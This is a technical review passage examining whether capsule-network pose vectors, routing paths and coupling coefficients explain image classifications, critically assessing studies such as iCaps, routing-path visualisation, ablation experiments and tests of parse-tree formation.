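In matrix capsules with EM routing, the pose and the activation are separate outputs. If a cluster of votes moves without becoming looser, the pose changes but the activation does not fall. In a 2025 proceedings paper, Bondarenko and colleagues took one sample of each digit and perturbed each of the 16 pose entries from −0.3 to 0.3. Changing these entries after routing does not affect the class activation. As in the 2017 network, some entries combined global variations and others controlled a local part, such as the curve at the top of a 7, the length of the lower curve of a 5, or how far the top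 of a 4 is open. They concluded that the matrix encodes the configuration of features but "not necessarily a physical pose", and that what it encodes depends heavily on the dataset. Their network had 97% accuracy on MNIST, and they had trouble reproducing the performance of the original.

The class-capsule dimensions describe the digit as the network represents it, in enough detail to redraw it. An explanation of the classification would also have to connect that description to the capsule's length and to the lengths of the other nine capsules, which the procedure sets to zero before the decoder runs. The description and the lengths may well be connected, because a capsule's direction and length come from the same votes. An unusual slant, for example, might make the votes disagree and so shorten the capsule. Testing this would require changing the slant in the input image and measuring all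 ten lengths.

Tawalbeh and Oramas came closest to this. They fed the redrawn digits back into the network and measured its accuracy. Accuracy stayed fairly high in the 2017 design but fell gradually in the EM network towards the upper end of the measured range. We would expect high accuracy if the dimensions describe variation within a class and not what makes a 5 a 5. But the decoder makes the result hard to interpret. Its 16 non-zero inputs always occupy the positions reserved for one digit, so it receives the class along with the description. It may therefore draw a convincing 5 even from a vector that has lost much of the information about the image. Accuracy also reflects only changes large enough to alter the network's decision.

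The same difficulty affects reconstructions of mistakes. Sabour and colleagues show a 5 that the network classified as a 3, redrawn once from each capsule, and write that this explains the confusion. The two drawings show that the image is ambiguous, but not which of its features made the capsule for 3 longer. Part of the resemblance to a 3 also arises because the decoder received the inputs for 3. A decoder shared between classes, like that of Rajasegaran and colleagues, could do the opposite and redraw a long capsule for 5 as a 3, because it receives only the capsule's entries.

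Many capsule networks have no decoder. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* explains that a decoder improves performance mostly on simple datasets, and *Self-Supervised Learning for Pre-training Capsule Networks* (2025), which concerns medical images, describes it as optional. In networks that have one, the decoder influences the capsules during training. When Sabour and colleagues trained without it, the error on MNIST rose from 0.25% to 0.35%. Bondarenko and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy without the decoder (98%) than with it (97%). Without a decoder, both networks classified nearly all digits correctly even though they never learned to redraw them. A CNN can also use the same decoder, as in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021).

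*Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) applies this interpretation of length and direction to data that can't be reconstructed as an image of a digit. It treats the length of a class capsule as the strength of support for a class and its direction as the latent factors expressed in text, sentiment or image features. This is a fair description of how the capsule works, but a lender who wants to know why an application scored badly needs to know which factors changed the length.

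### iCaps and what matters for the class

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020) share part of this criticism in *iCaps*. They think class capsules offer some interpretability, but less than they could, because the capsules contain information irrelevant to the classification and because a single concept can occupy several dimensions, whose values may then contradict each other.

Their network, built on DeepCaps, represents each image with two vectors. The class capsule, $c$, is supposed to hold everything relevant to the class, and a separate encoder outputs a residual vector, $r$, for the rest. A generator produces an image from both. For digits, $c$ has 4 entries and $r$ has 8. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that Jung and colleagues classified by gender, they have 8 and 16.

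Training uses pairs of images from different classes, such as a 3 and a 7. The generator combines the $c$ of the 3 with the $r$ of the 7, and the classifier is trained to label the result a 3 and give it the same class scores as a 3 generated with its own residual. If the residual contained features that identify a 7, the swapped image would look partly like a 7 and the loss would rise. The encoder is also trained to recover the 7's residual from the swapped image. Another term widens the smallest gap between the classes over all the entries of $c$, so that each entry helps to tell them apart. Swapped images have no real counterparts to compare them with, so another network is used to check whether they look realistic.

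Jung and colleagues deal with overlap by having the generator produce two images that differ in one entry of $c$. Another network has to identify that entry. It can't tell two entries apart if they have the same visible effect, so training pushes their effects apart. In the published pictures, the rows are clearly more distinct with this regulariser than without it. People still name the entries afterwards by looking at images, whereas some other capsule networks tie dimensions to human labels during training.

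On MNIST, the four entries of $c$ correspond to a large circle, a straight line, a small circle at the bottom, and an upper part that turns into a line. Stroke thickness and skew, the best-known properties of the 2017 class capsule, ended up in the residual. So according to the division that iCaps learned, the most readable dimensions of the earlier network had little to do with which digit was in the image. The pictures used to name the entries of $c$ also include values that no image can produce. Each row varies an entry from −1 to 1, but a squashed capsule is always shorter than 1, so the values at either end are impossible.

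To check the separation, Jung and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the class from $r$ alone. Its accuracy was at chance level, 9.9% on MNIST and SVHN and 50.1% on CelebA. In the same test on CelebA, accuracy was about 79% for the residuals of two earlier methods and 51.7% for those of a third, LORD. This is good evidence that class information doesn't leak into the residual. But Jung and colleagues set out to remove irrelevant information from the class capsule, and the test doesn't measure whether they succeeded. They also report that every entry of $c$ shares information with the class label. This shows that each entry contains relevant information, but it may also contain irrelevant information.

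The claim that iCaps has "no performance degradation" is only partly true. iCaps scored 99.2% on MNIST, compared with 99.7% for DeepCaps, and 98.4% on CelebA, compared with 97.4%. On SVHN it scored 92.0% against DeepCaps' 97.1%, so it made almost three times as many mistakes.

### Two faces explained by iCaps

Jung and colleagues named the eight CelebA entries after examining test photographs with low and high values, then used the values to explain individual classifications. In all their examples, the reported confidence equals the length of the vector of eight values, up to rounding, so squaring a value gives its exact share of the squared length. The shares below are calculated from their figures for two correct classifications, each with a confidence of 0.999.

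| Concept | Woman: value | Woman: share | Man: value | Man: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.073 | 1% | 0.439 | 19% |
| Hair length | −0.271 | 7% | 0.411 | 17% |
| Makeup | −0.364 | 13% | 0.325 | 11% |
| Skin tone | −0.469 | 22% | 0.300 | 9% |
| Men's bangs | 0.306 | 9% | −0.344 | 12% |
| Clothes | 0.175 | 3% | −0.370 | 14% |
| Beard | 0.408 | 17% | −0.410 | 17% |
| Smiling | −0.523 | 27% | 0.124 | 2% |

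Jung and colleagues write that the network classified the first photograph as a woman because of long hair, pale skin, a smile, and the absence of a beard and of men's bangs. Their list leaves out makeup, whose share is almost twice that of hair length. A larger problem is that the capsule's score doesn't depend on the signs of its entries, although a reader can tell from the signs that the face resembles the women in the training data. Reversing the sign of the smile entry would turn it from a value typical of women in this dataset into one typical of men, but the capsule's length and the confidence of 0.999 would stay the same.

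The explanation of low confidence has a similar weakness. For a misclassified man with a confidence of 0.087, all eight values lie between −0.054 and 0.043, and Jung and colleagues say that the network found no strong relevance to any concept. But a vector of length 0.087 can't have large entries, so the small values follow from the low confidence and don't explain it.

The named entries were still useful for finding bias. Age, skin tone and smiling became class-relevant concepts, and when Jung and colleagues checked the dataset's labels, they found about twice as many women as men among people labelled young or smiling, and three times as many among those labelled pale. This finding doesn't depend on the explanation of any single photograph.

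iCaps also has the parts needed for a better test of its explanations. One could change the smile entry, have the generator draw the new face, run that face through the network, and measure both class capsules. If the capsule for women became shorter or the capsule for men longer, the smile would count as a reason for the decision. The main experiments don't include this test, or one in which people use the eight values to predict what the network will do.

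## Following the routing path from parts to class

The 16 numbers of a class capsule describe the digit but don't identify the primary capsules that produced them. Shahroudnejad and colleagues argued that these capsules can be traced through the chain of strong links that routing leaves between parts and class, which they called the "relevance path by agreement".

In their hypothetical face detector, five active parts cast conflicting votes, and someone could follow the routing path to find out why the score for "face" is low. The low score could mean a part is missing or the parts are in the wrong arrangement. All five capsules are active, so the arrangement must be at fault. A heatmap wouldn't separate these causes because it shows only where the evidence is.

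But the coupling coefficients contribute nothing to this explanation. Suppose the face capsule is the only one in its layer. A softmax over a single capsule always returns 1, so every part sends its whole vote to the face. If five votes of length 1 agree, their sum has length 5, and squashing turns it into a score of 0.96. If most of them cancel and leave a sum of length 0.5, the score is 0.20. The coefficients are identical in both cases, so a path drawn from them alone would not show whether the votes agree, which is the most attractive feature of the example.

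The MNIST experiments by Shahroudnejad and colleagues didn't test the routing path. Changing the two numbers in a class capsule altered the thickness and shape of the redrawn digit together. Among 1,000 test images, the true class had the second-longest capsule in every misclassified image except one, where it had the third-longest. The researchers suggest showing users these runner-up classes as alternatives, which may be useful, but any classifier that scores all the classes can do this.

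In *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition*, Gu took nearly the opposite view of routing, which had supplied the explanation in 2018. Gu thought capsule networks lacked interpretability, partly because iterative routing makes it hard to apply the saliency methods designed for CNNs. The paper replaces the routing mechanism.

### Mapping the path onto the image

In *Interpreting Capsule Networks for Image Classification by Routing Path Visualization*, Bhullar, Czomko and colleagues (2025) map how much of each image region the network routes to a given capsule. They report that the maps can locate the predicted class precisely, even though the networks learned only from images and class labels. They are more cautious about explaining decisions, writing that the maps can help people interpret what a capsule detects and "speculate how the network makes a prediction".

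In an earlier application in astronomy, *A Package for the Automated Classification of Images Containing Supernova Light Echoes*, Bhullar, Ali and Welch (2022) searched telescope images for light echoes, which form when dust between the stars scatters the light of an exploded star. They had only 22 large images with echoes, which they cut into small ones. They used 350 of these, half of which showed at least part of an echo. In their main network, a layer of convolutional capsules feeds further layers of 24, 8 and 1 capsules, and the length of the last capsule is the score for a light echo. The network classified about 90% of the 50 test images correctly. They then ran it on more than 13,000 images in which a year-long manual search had found no echoes, and it identified some that the search had missed.

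Because the last layer has only one capsule, all its coefficients equal 1, as in the face example above. Bhullar and colleagues point out that its map is therefore the sum of the maps of the eight capsules below it. The summed map can show where the network found something like a light echo, but not which capsule was responsible, so they recommend looking at the eight maps separately. If one of these capsules responds to a camera artefact, it may make the final capsule's output wrong, and the developers can change the training images or the architecture. Training doesn't determine what the intermediate capsules detect, so a person has to work it out from the bright regions.

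*Showing AI's Work* (Safdari, 2026), a news story from the university where Bhullar developed the method, describes a similar use on brain scans. Besides the tumour, the maps highlighted the skull outline and the position of the slice. In the dataset, some tumour types may appear mostly at certain slice positions, so the network may have learned to use position as a shortcut. The maps give good reason to suspect this but can't confirm it, because the amount routed from a region doesn't measure how much that region contributed to the score. A more direct test would be to erase the skull outline and classify the scans again.

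Czomko claims in the same story that the method can locate specific pixels, but the light-echo network is less precise than that. Each capsule in its lowest layer receives input from a patch of 21 by 21 pixels, and neighbouring patches are 6 pixels apart, so the map of a 200-by-200 image has only about 30 by 30 cells. A map can also locate a light echo accurately without being faithful, because it may cover the entire echo, just as an astronomer would outline it, even if the score depended on only one edge.

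### Searching for paths under EM routing

Bondarenko and colleagues looked for paths in a deeper network trained on MNIST, with a primary capsule layer, two intermediate capsule layers and a class layer. They started with the activations, because a capsule that is active for only one digit might represent a feature unique to that digit. As expected, the correct digit's class capsule had the highest mean activation. But the primary capsules' activations were between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 for every digit, and even in the layer just below the class capsules, the mean activations looked very similar across digits. If a parse tree consists of the active capsules, there is no obvious way to pick its nodes in this network.

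They then averaged the routing coefficient for each pair of connected capsules over all training images and used these averages to rank the capsules. A lower capsule ranked high if its averages varied a lot across the capsules above it, meaning it was routed more strongly to some of them than to others. They kept only the highest-ranked capsules, masking 14% of the primary capsules, 42% of those in the first intermediate layer and 58% of those in the second. Accuracy fell from 97% to 91%.

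Bondarenko and colleagues describe this as masking about 20% of the network's capsules. But most of the capsules are primary ones, and almost half of those in the two intermediate layers were masked. The network still classified 91% of the digits correctly, which shows that it can do without many of its capsules.

Masking a single layer never lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point, but masking both intermediate layers lowered it to 92%. One possible reason is that capsules in an intact layer can make up for losses in the other. The result also suggests a problem with choosing capsules layer by layer. A capsule may rank high in its own layer without depending much on the capsules kept below it, in which case the selected capsules don't form a path.

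Averaging over images also lowers the rank of capsules whose routing varies. Suppose a capsule sends nearly all of its vote to one parent in half of the images and to a different parent in the rest. Its routing is clear in every image, but it ranks below a capsule that always favors the same parent. Parse trees were meant to capture this kind of variation between images. The mask is also the same for all images and digits, so it identifies a smaller network that still works but doesn't explain a particular classification. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest ranking the capsules separately for each class as a next step.

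### Keeping only the path

Tawalbeh and Oramas carried out the most extensive ablation, an experiment in which researchers switch off parts of a network and measure the effect. They first averaged the feature map of each filter in the convolutional layer and kept the filters with the highest averages. They then selected primary capsules by their coupling coefficients, in two ways:

- The forward path is class-agnostic. It ranks the coefficients towards all the classes, discards those of 0.4 or less, and keeps the capsules with the largest of the rest.
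- The backward path is class-aware. The network classifies the image first, and the method then ranks only the coefficients towards the predicted class.

They set all other filters and capsules to zero and ran the image through what was left. After trying different numbers on validation images, they kept 35 filters and 10 primary capsules for MNIST and SVHN.

It isn't clear how small a selection of 10 capsules is, because the paper could be counting either types of capsule or individual capsules. It describes the primary layer as having 32 capsules, which are really 32 types, each repeated across a grid. If the 10 are types, they include 360 of the 1,152 individual capsules on MNIST. But a later experiment uses the top 200 units, which is more than the number of types, so the 10 could also be individual capsules, which would be less than 1% of the layer.

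Test accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Routing | Part of network used | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Whole | 99.1 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 84.3 |
| Dynamic | Forward path | 95.1 | 88.3 | 86.2 | 99.7 |
| Dynamic | Backward path | 78.5 | 87.2 | 80.6 | 99.9 |
| EM | Whole | 98.0 | 80.0 | 85.7 | 72.2 |
| EM | Forward path | 97.8 | 78.9 | 85.2 | 65.0 |
| EM | Backward path | 97.6 | 78.7 | 85.1 | 71.2 |

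With dynamic routing on MNIST, accuracy using the forward path is far above chance, so the selected units must carry most of the information needed to recognise a digit. They don't carry all of it, since the error rate rises from 0.9% to 4.9%. With the backward path, it rises to 21.5%.

The backward method's result casts doubt on the idea of a relevance path. Shahroudnejad and colleagues describe a path made of strong links to the detected class, which are the links the backward method selects. Yet with dynamic routing, the backward method does worse than the forward method on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. If the coefficients towards the predicted class measured importance, knowing that class should have helped. One likely reason it didn't is that a capsule can have a high coefficient without contributing much to the class.

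Under EM routing, both paths stay within 1.3 percentage points of the whole network on the same three datasets. I don't think this shows that EM routing finds better paths.

 

The EM network needed slightly more units to reach comparable accuracy, and the whole network was already 11 points worse on SVHN.

These experiments lack two controls. The first is to keep the same number of randomly chosen capsules, which would show whether the coefficients select capsules better than chance. This matters because Bondarenko and colleagues' network had many more capsules than it needed. The second is to remove the path and keep everything else. If the network still classified correctly, the path would be sufficient for the output but not necessary, and some other set of capsules would explain the output equally well. The choice of filters also affects the results, although it has nothing to do with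 routing. On SVHN, keeping only 35 filters lowered accuracy even with all the primary capsules in place.

Tawalbeh and Oramas also compared the capsules selected for different classes. With dynamic routing on MNIST, the digits 1 and 7 shared four of their ten selected capsules, and 3 and 5 shared three. On CelebA, the classes for men and women shared none. The shared capsules were much less active than those selected for only one class. Tawalbeh and Oramas suggest that shared capsules represent features common to similar classes, which would fit the idea of reusable parts. But a capsule for a long stroke found in both a 1 and a 7 should be strongly active for both, so the shared capsules are poor candidates for such parts.

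### The CIFAR-10 result

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With dynamic routing, the whole network classified 84.3% of its test images correctly, while the backward path reached 99.9%. Tawalbeh and Oramas note, without explaining why, that the paths do better on this dataset.

Removing units can improve a classifier slightly by removing noise. With EM routing, for example, validation accuracy on MNIST rose from 98.1% to 98.8% on the forward path. On CIFAR-10, however, the reduced network would have to correct almost every mistake the whole network makes. This is especially implausible for the backward path. The whole network misclassifies about 16% of the test images, and for those images the method keeps the capsules with the strongest links to the wrong class, so the reduced network should mostly repeat the mistakes.

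The result could be an error in the table, or the path and the whole network may have been tested on different images. The true labels may instead have influenced the selection, although the published procedure uses the predicted class. The EM network shows no such improvement, and the paper gives the number of units kept only for MNIST and SVHN. The 99.9% shouldn't count as evidence that routing paths work unless someone reproduces it.

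### Overlap between part and whole heatmaps

To test whether the selected capsules represent parts, which ablation doesn't do, Tawalbeh and Oramas compared the heatmaps of primary capsules with those of class capsules, reasoning that a part should lie within its whole. To make a primary capsule's heatmap, they let only that capsule's output through and computed the gradient of the resulting prediction with respect to the input pixels. They turned the class capsule's heatmap into a mask by keeping the pixels above a threshold.

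Their score, relevance mass accuracy (RMA), is the share of the part's heatmap that falls inside this mask. If $h(p)$ is the value of the part's heatmap at pixel $p$ and $M$ is the set of pixels in the mask, then

$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} h(p)}{\sum_{p} h(p)}$$

A part that lies entirely inside the whole scores 100%, however small it is. Tawalbeh and Oramas selected the top 200 capsules with the backward method and scored them both one at a time and combined, taking the highest value at each pixel. The mean scores, in percent, were:

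| Dataset | Dynamic, single: 0.1 | Dynamic, single: 0.5 | Dynamic, combined: 0.1 | Dynamic, combined: 0.5 | EM, single: 0.1 | EM, single: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 3 | 31 | 3 | 22 | 2 |
| SVHN | 60 | 6 | 55 | 7 | 52 | 4 |
| CelebA | 44 | 4 | 33 | 3 | 52 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73 | 5 | 62 | 4 | 50 | 1 |

Tawalbeh and Oramas take the low scores as a sign that capsule networks may not encode part-whole relationships effectively. But the scores are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the mask. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would score the fraction of the image that the mask covers. If a threshold of 0.5 left 24 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels in the mask, such a heatmap would score 3%, the same as the measured value. Likewise, the 73% on CIFAR-10 may mean that the parts lie within the whole, or only that the mask is large at a threshold of 0.1. Scores for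 capsules with weak links to the class would provide a baseline, but the paper reports none.

Tawalbeh and Oramas caution that sparse heatmaps may have lowered the scores, because measures like RMA favour smooth, continuous ones. Combining 200 capsules produced heatmaps that covered much more of the object on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, but the scores fell because the mask still consisted of scattered pixels. They propose repeating the test with Grad-CAM to find out whether the heatmaps or the measure caused the low scores.

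The heatmaps are also post-hoc explanations, so a low score may reflect a failure of the gradients instead of the routing. The network makes a new prediction using only a single capsule's output, so the gradient for that capsule may be for the wrong class. A high score wouldn't be conclusive either, because a capsule that responds to a patch of fur inside a cat would score well without representing an ear, a leg or any other part that a person would name.

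The ablations are better evidence, but only for a narrower claim. They can identify a set of capsules that is enough to produce most of the network's outputs, as the forward path does on MNIST. Ablation alone can't show that one of those capsules stands for the loop of a 9, because someone would have to check that the capsule responds to the same feature across many images.

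## Whether routing produces a parse tree

For routing to produce a parse tree, each capsule must represent the same kind of thing whenever it is active, and its strong links must show what that thing is part of in the given image. Mitterreiter and colleagues tested both requirements in 2023 and concluded that capsule networks of the 2017 type meet neither.

They state the requirements as two assumptions. The first is that the active capsules represent visual entities independently of viewpoint. If someone tilts a 7, the same capsules should stay active at the same lengths, and only their directions should change. The second is that the coupling coefficients represent part-whole relations, with parts in the lower layers and composite objects in the higher ones. They infer from the second that the coefficients should be specific to the input image, and much of their argument depends on this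 inference.

### 121 networks on two datasets

Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 architectures with one to eight routing steps, 81 on digits and 40 on CIFAR-10. For digits they used the AffNIST benchmark, on which Sabour and colleagues had tested the 2017 network. The networks learn from MNIST digits placed at random on a larger black background, then classify digits that are also rotated by up to 20 degrees, sheared, and stretched or shrunk by up to a fifth. Training stopped when a network reached 99.2% on ordinary digits, so a lower AffNIST score should reflect weaker robustness rather than weaker training.

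These networks differ from the 2017 one in several ways. Five convolutional layers produce a small number of primary capsules, 16 in the main example, and each capsule receives input from the whole image instead of a 17-by-17 patch. Routing runs for ten passes instead of three, and the starting scores are learned. The squashing function is different because the original shrinks weak signals so much that stacking layers becomes difficult. For a sum of votes with length 0.1, the original function returns a vector of length 0.01, and the new one returns a vector of length 0.095.

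### How much the routing varies

To measure how much a capsule's routing varies, Mitterreiter and colleagues compute the standard deviation of each of its coupling coefficients over all images. They compare this with a "perfect" routing, in which the capsule sends its whole vote to one target per image and chooses each of the $n$ targets equally often. In that case every coefficient is 1 in a fraction $1/n$ of the images and 0 in the rest. The dynamic routing rate is the average ratio between the two standard deviations:

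$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\operatorname{std}(c_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the coefficient towards target $j$. Multiplying the rate by $n$ gives what they call the expected number of targets.

The main example has five capsule layers and therefore four routing steps. Averaged over ten trained networks, the results on AffNIST were:

| Capsule layer | Live capsules | Active per image | Dead | Routing rate | Expected targets |
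|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary) | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0% | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 7% | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 56% | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 63% | 0.38 | 3.78 |
| 5 (class) | 10.0 | 3.1 | 0% | – | – |

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude from the values below 2 that routing from layers 2 and 3 is "almost static", meaning that once a capsule is active, the destination of its vote is mostly fixed. They attribute the higher value in layer 4 to the classification loss, which acts directly on the class capsules above that layer.

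The name "expected number of targets" is misleading. A capsule that sends its whole vote to the same target in every image has a standard deviation of zero, so it scores 0, not 1. A capsule that alternates evenly between two of ten targets scores 3.3, not 2. In one of the deeper digit networks, the capsules of one layer have an expected 0.57 targets, even though each capsule's coefficients sum to 1 in every image.

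Dead capsules also lower the count. The published figures fit the formula only if $n$ is the number of live capsules in the next layer. For layer 2, 0.25 × 7.0 is 1.75, and for layer 1, 0.30 × 14.9 is about 4.5. Layers 1 and 3 have the same rate, so the large difference between their counts comes from the number of live capsules in the next layer. If all 16 capsules had stayed alive at the same rates, the counts for layers 2 and 3 would have been 4.0 and 4.8.

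But the rate isn't a neutral measure either, because the same behaviour gets a higher rate when there are fewer targets. Adding up the standard deviations of a capsule's coefficients gives a fairer comparison. From the published figures, this sum is roughly 1.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1 for the four routing steps, while an even switch between two targets would give 1.0. Routing therefore varies 40 to 50% less in the middle of the network, not 60% less as the counts suggest. A layer-2 capsule would get about the published score if it sent its whole vote to one target in 90% of the images and to another in the other 10%.

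A low score also doesn't show whether the links are sharp. A capsule scores 0 if it always sends its whole vote to the same parent, but also if it always divides its vote evenly among all its targets, which leaves it with no clear parent. *Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning* (2020) measures sharpness separately, by the entropy of the coefficients, which is low when one of them dominates. It argues that when the entropy is high, capsule networks combine parts in much the same way as CNNs, and notes that dynamic routing doesn't always give low entropy.

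Another way of measuring variety gives nearly the opposite result. *Capsule Networks Do Not Need to Model Everything* (2022) rounds the coupling coefficients to a few levels and counts the distinct patterns. It finds 8,147 patterns for the 10,000 MNIST test images, which it considers too many for the routing to be explainable. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* uses the same approach and calls the entropy of the patterns the "simplicity" of the parse tree, where lower values mean fewer trees.

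These findings come from different networks, but they could both be true of the same one, because a small change in a single coefficient is enough to create a new pattern but barely changes the routing rate. Mitterreiter and colleagues also treat more variety as better, whereas the pattern count is better when there is less. A parse tree needs routing that varies with the parts of the image, and neither measure tests for that. A suitable test would compare how much the coefficients differ between two different 7s with how much they differ between a 7 and a 0.

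### Links that should stay the same

A network can have static routing and still represent part-whole structure. Suppose a capsule represents a left eye. In every image where it is active, it should send its vote to the face capsule, so its coefficients should hardly vary. Peer, Stabinger and Rodriguez-Sanchez, whose criteria *ParseCaps* adopts, require each lower capsule to connect to only one parent. A network that fully met this requirement, with the same parent in every image, would score close to zero on the measure Mitterreiter and colleagues use.

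Routing has to vary only for parts that can belong to several wholes, such as a long stroke that appears in both a 1 and a 7. The amount of variation a good parse tree should have therefore depends on how specialised its parts are. Mitterreiter and colleagues didn't determine what the capsules represent, so they had no expected value to compare the rates with.

But if the links stay the same, the trees of different images can differ only in which capsules are active. In the main example, all 16 primary capsules are active for every image, with an average length of 0.95, and the same holds for every other network whose activations Mitterreiter and colleagues report. A capsule for a straight stroke should be active for a 7 and inactive for a 0. Since the capsules' lengths hardly differ between the two digits, the information that distinguishes the digits must leave this layer mainly through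 the capsules' directions, which were supposed to encode properties such as position and slant.

The strongest evidence against a parse tree comes from the best CIFAR-10 network with a single routing step. Its routing rate was only 0.06, which means that a typical coefficient varied across images with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Dead capsules can't explain the low rate, because the network has none. All 128 of its primary capsules were active for every image. It therefore had almost the same nodes and links beneath the class capsules for a frog as for a truck, yet it classified 78% of the validation images correctly. The argument about parts with a single parent doesn't show that this network builds a parse tree, because in a parse tree either the parts or the links have to change with the image.

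The evidence from the main digit network is less clear. Its tree varies between images, but nobody has shown that the differences correspond to loops or strokes. Although the primary capsules are always active, the links from them vary, and some live capsules in the layers above switch on and off. In layer 4, for example, about 3.5 of the 5.9 live capsules are active for an average image.

Contrary to another argument by Mitterreiter and colleagues, a layer can carry separate information for each class even if it has fewer active capsules than there are classes. Three active capsules can be chosen from six in 20 ways, and digits can share parts, as a 6, an 8 and a 9 share a loop. The main network reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits with about six live capsules in layer 4.

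Mitterreiter and colleagues suspect that the convolutional layers fail to produce suitable primary capsules. *SynDaCaTE* (2025) supports this by using artificial images whose parts are known to show that the 2017 model has more trouble inferring parts from an image than wholes from parts. Routing might therefore work better if the primary capsules represented parts well, but it can't build a meaningful tree from capsules that don't represent parts.

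### Moving and tilting the digit

To test the first assumption, Mitterreiter and colleagues gave each network pairs of images showing the same digit before and after a transformation. For each capsule, they collected its lengths for the original images in a vector $\mathbf{a}$ and its lengths for the transformed images in a vector $\mathbf{b}$. They then computed

$$\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

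and averaged the result over the capsules of each layer. If viewpoint didn't affect the lengths, this value would be 1. It fell in every intermediate layer as the transformation became stronger, whether they rotated, sheared, scaled or shifted the digit. They also show two similar images of a digit for which the network produced visibly different trees.

This measure is lenient. It doesn't subtract the average length, so a capsule that is always strongly active scores close to 1 even if its small fluctuations are unrelated in the two sets of images. The score would still be exactly 1 if every length were halved in one set. A clear fall in this score is therefore stronger evidence against invariance than a clear fall in an ordinary correlation would be. Dead capsules might produce arbitrary scores because their outputs are tiny, but they can't explain the fall in the primary layer, which has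 no dead capsules.

The networks had never seen rotated or sheared digits in training, which might explain why the scores fell for those digits. But the scores also fell for shifted digits, even though the networks had seen digits in random positions. Generalising to new viewpoints was also one of the main reasons for introducing capsules.

Mitterreiter and colleagues found that the scores of the primary capsules also fell in the original 2017 network, but this result is harder to interpret. When a part moves in that network, a neighbouring capsule of the same type may represent it instead, so a change in individual capsules doesn't show that the network no longer represents the part. In the networks with 16 primary capsules, each capsule covers the whole image, so this explanation doesn't apply.

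The test examined capsule lengths, not coupling coefficients, so it concerns the nodes of the tree more than its links. It still matters for explanation, because if shifting a 7 by a few pixels changes which capsules are active, an explanation that lists the active capsules would give different parts for a digit that a person sees as the same.

### How capsules die

A capsule that never becomes active can't be a node in any parse tree. Mitterreiter and colleagues call a capsule dead if both the mean and the standard deviation of its length over all images are below small thresholds. In their main example, 63% of the capsules in layer 4 are dead. They write that the share reaches 84% in other experiments, but in one layer of one of their digit networks, 29 of 32 capsules (91%) are dead.

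They explain this with the gradients that training uses to change the network. For a capsule below the top layer, with output $\mathbf{u}_i$ and votes $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} = \mathbf{W}_{ij}\mathbf{u}_i$, the gradients of the loss $L$ that reach the matrix and the capsule through the votes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{W}_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}}\,\mathbf{u}_i^{\top} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{u}_i} = \sum_j \mathbf{W}_{ij}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}}$$

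The gradient of a capsule's matrices is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient of the capsule is proportional to its matrices. If the output and the matrices are both small, training barely changes either, and if both reach zero, the capsule stays dead.

Class capsules are different because the loss acts on them directly. The gradient of the loss with respect to a class capsule doesn't shrink as the capsule gets shorter, so an inactive class capsule can always recover.

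The formulas show only that a capsule can get stuck. A capsule whose output is near zero still receives a gradient if its outgoing matrices are large, and the matrices that feed it can then grow and revive it. Such revival appears to be rare. Mitterreiter and colleagues tracked the main network during training and found that capsules that reached zero stayed there. The matrices leading to and from them stopped changing, while those between live capsules kept changing.

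Normalisation contributes to the problem because it doesn't ensure that each higher capsule receives a share of the votes. Attention weights sum to 1 for each output, so no output can be left without input.

Peer and colleagues want fewer parents than parts, and routing-by-agreement should activate fewer capsules in higher layers. But a dead capsule is inactive for every image, so it can't represent a whole that is present in some images and absent from others. Accuracy also falls with depth, from 79% for the best CIFAR-10 networks with two routing steps to 69% with four and 43% with six. A tree that shows how strokes form loops and loops form digits needs several steps, and these networks fail at that depth.

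### Giving every link the same coefficient

Uniform routing tests the tree more directly by fixing all the coefficients at the same value, which removes the tree. If a network needs image-specific links to classify images, this should lower its accuracy.

*Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) reports the most extensive test. It compared five routing algorithms, including the 2017 one and EM routing, with uniform coefficients in otherwise identical networks. On CIFAR-10, only one of the five did better than its uniform version, by 0.15 percentage points. Random coefficients did about as well, but they ranged only from 0.8 to 1.2 before the votes were combined, so they mildly disturbed uniform routing rather than producing a random tree.

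Gu and Tresp, in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, removed routing from the 2017 design, and *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* repeated the comparison with Hu as a third author. Together with the networks of Mitterreiter and colleagues, their results for dynamic routing were, as test or validation accuracy in percent:

| Study | Images | With routing | Uniform |
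|---|---|---|---|
| Paik and colleagues, three passes | CIFAR-10 | 88.4 | 90.9 |
| Paik and colleagues, three passes | smallNORB | 91.1 | 91.9 |
| *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* | CIFAR-10 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
| *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* | AffNIST | 79 | 81.8 |
| *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* | Overlapping digits | 95 | 95.5 |
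| *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* | Overlapping digits | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Mitterreiter and colleagues, best routed network | AffNIST | 88 | 92 |
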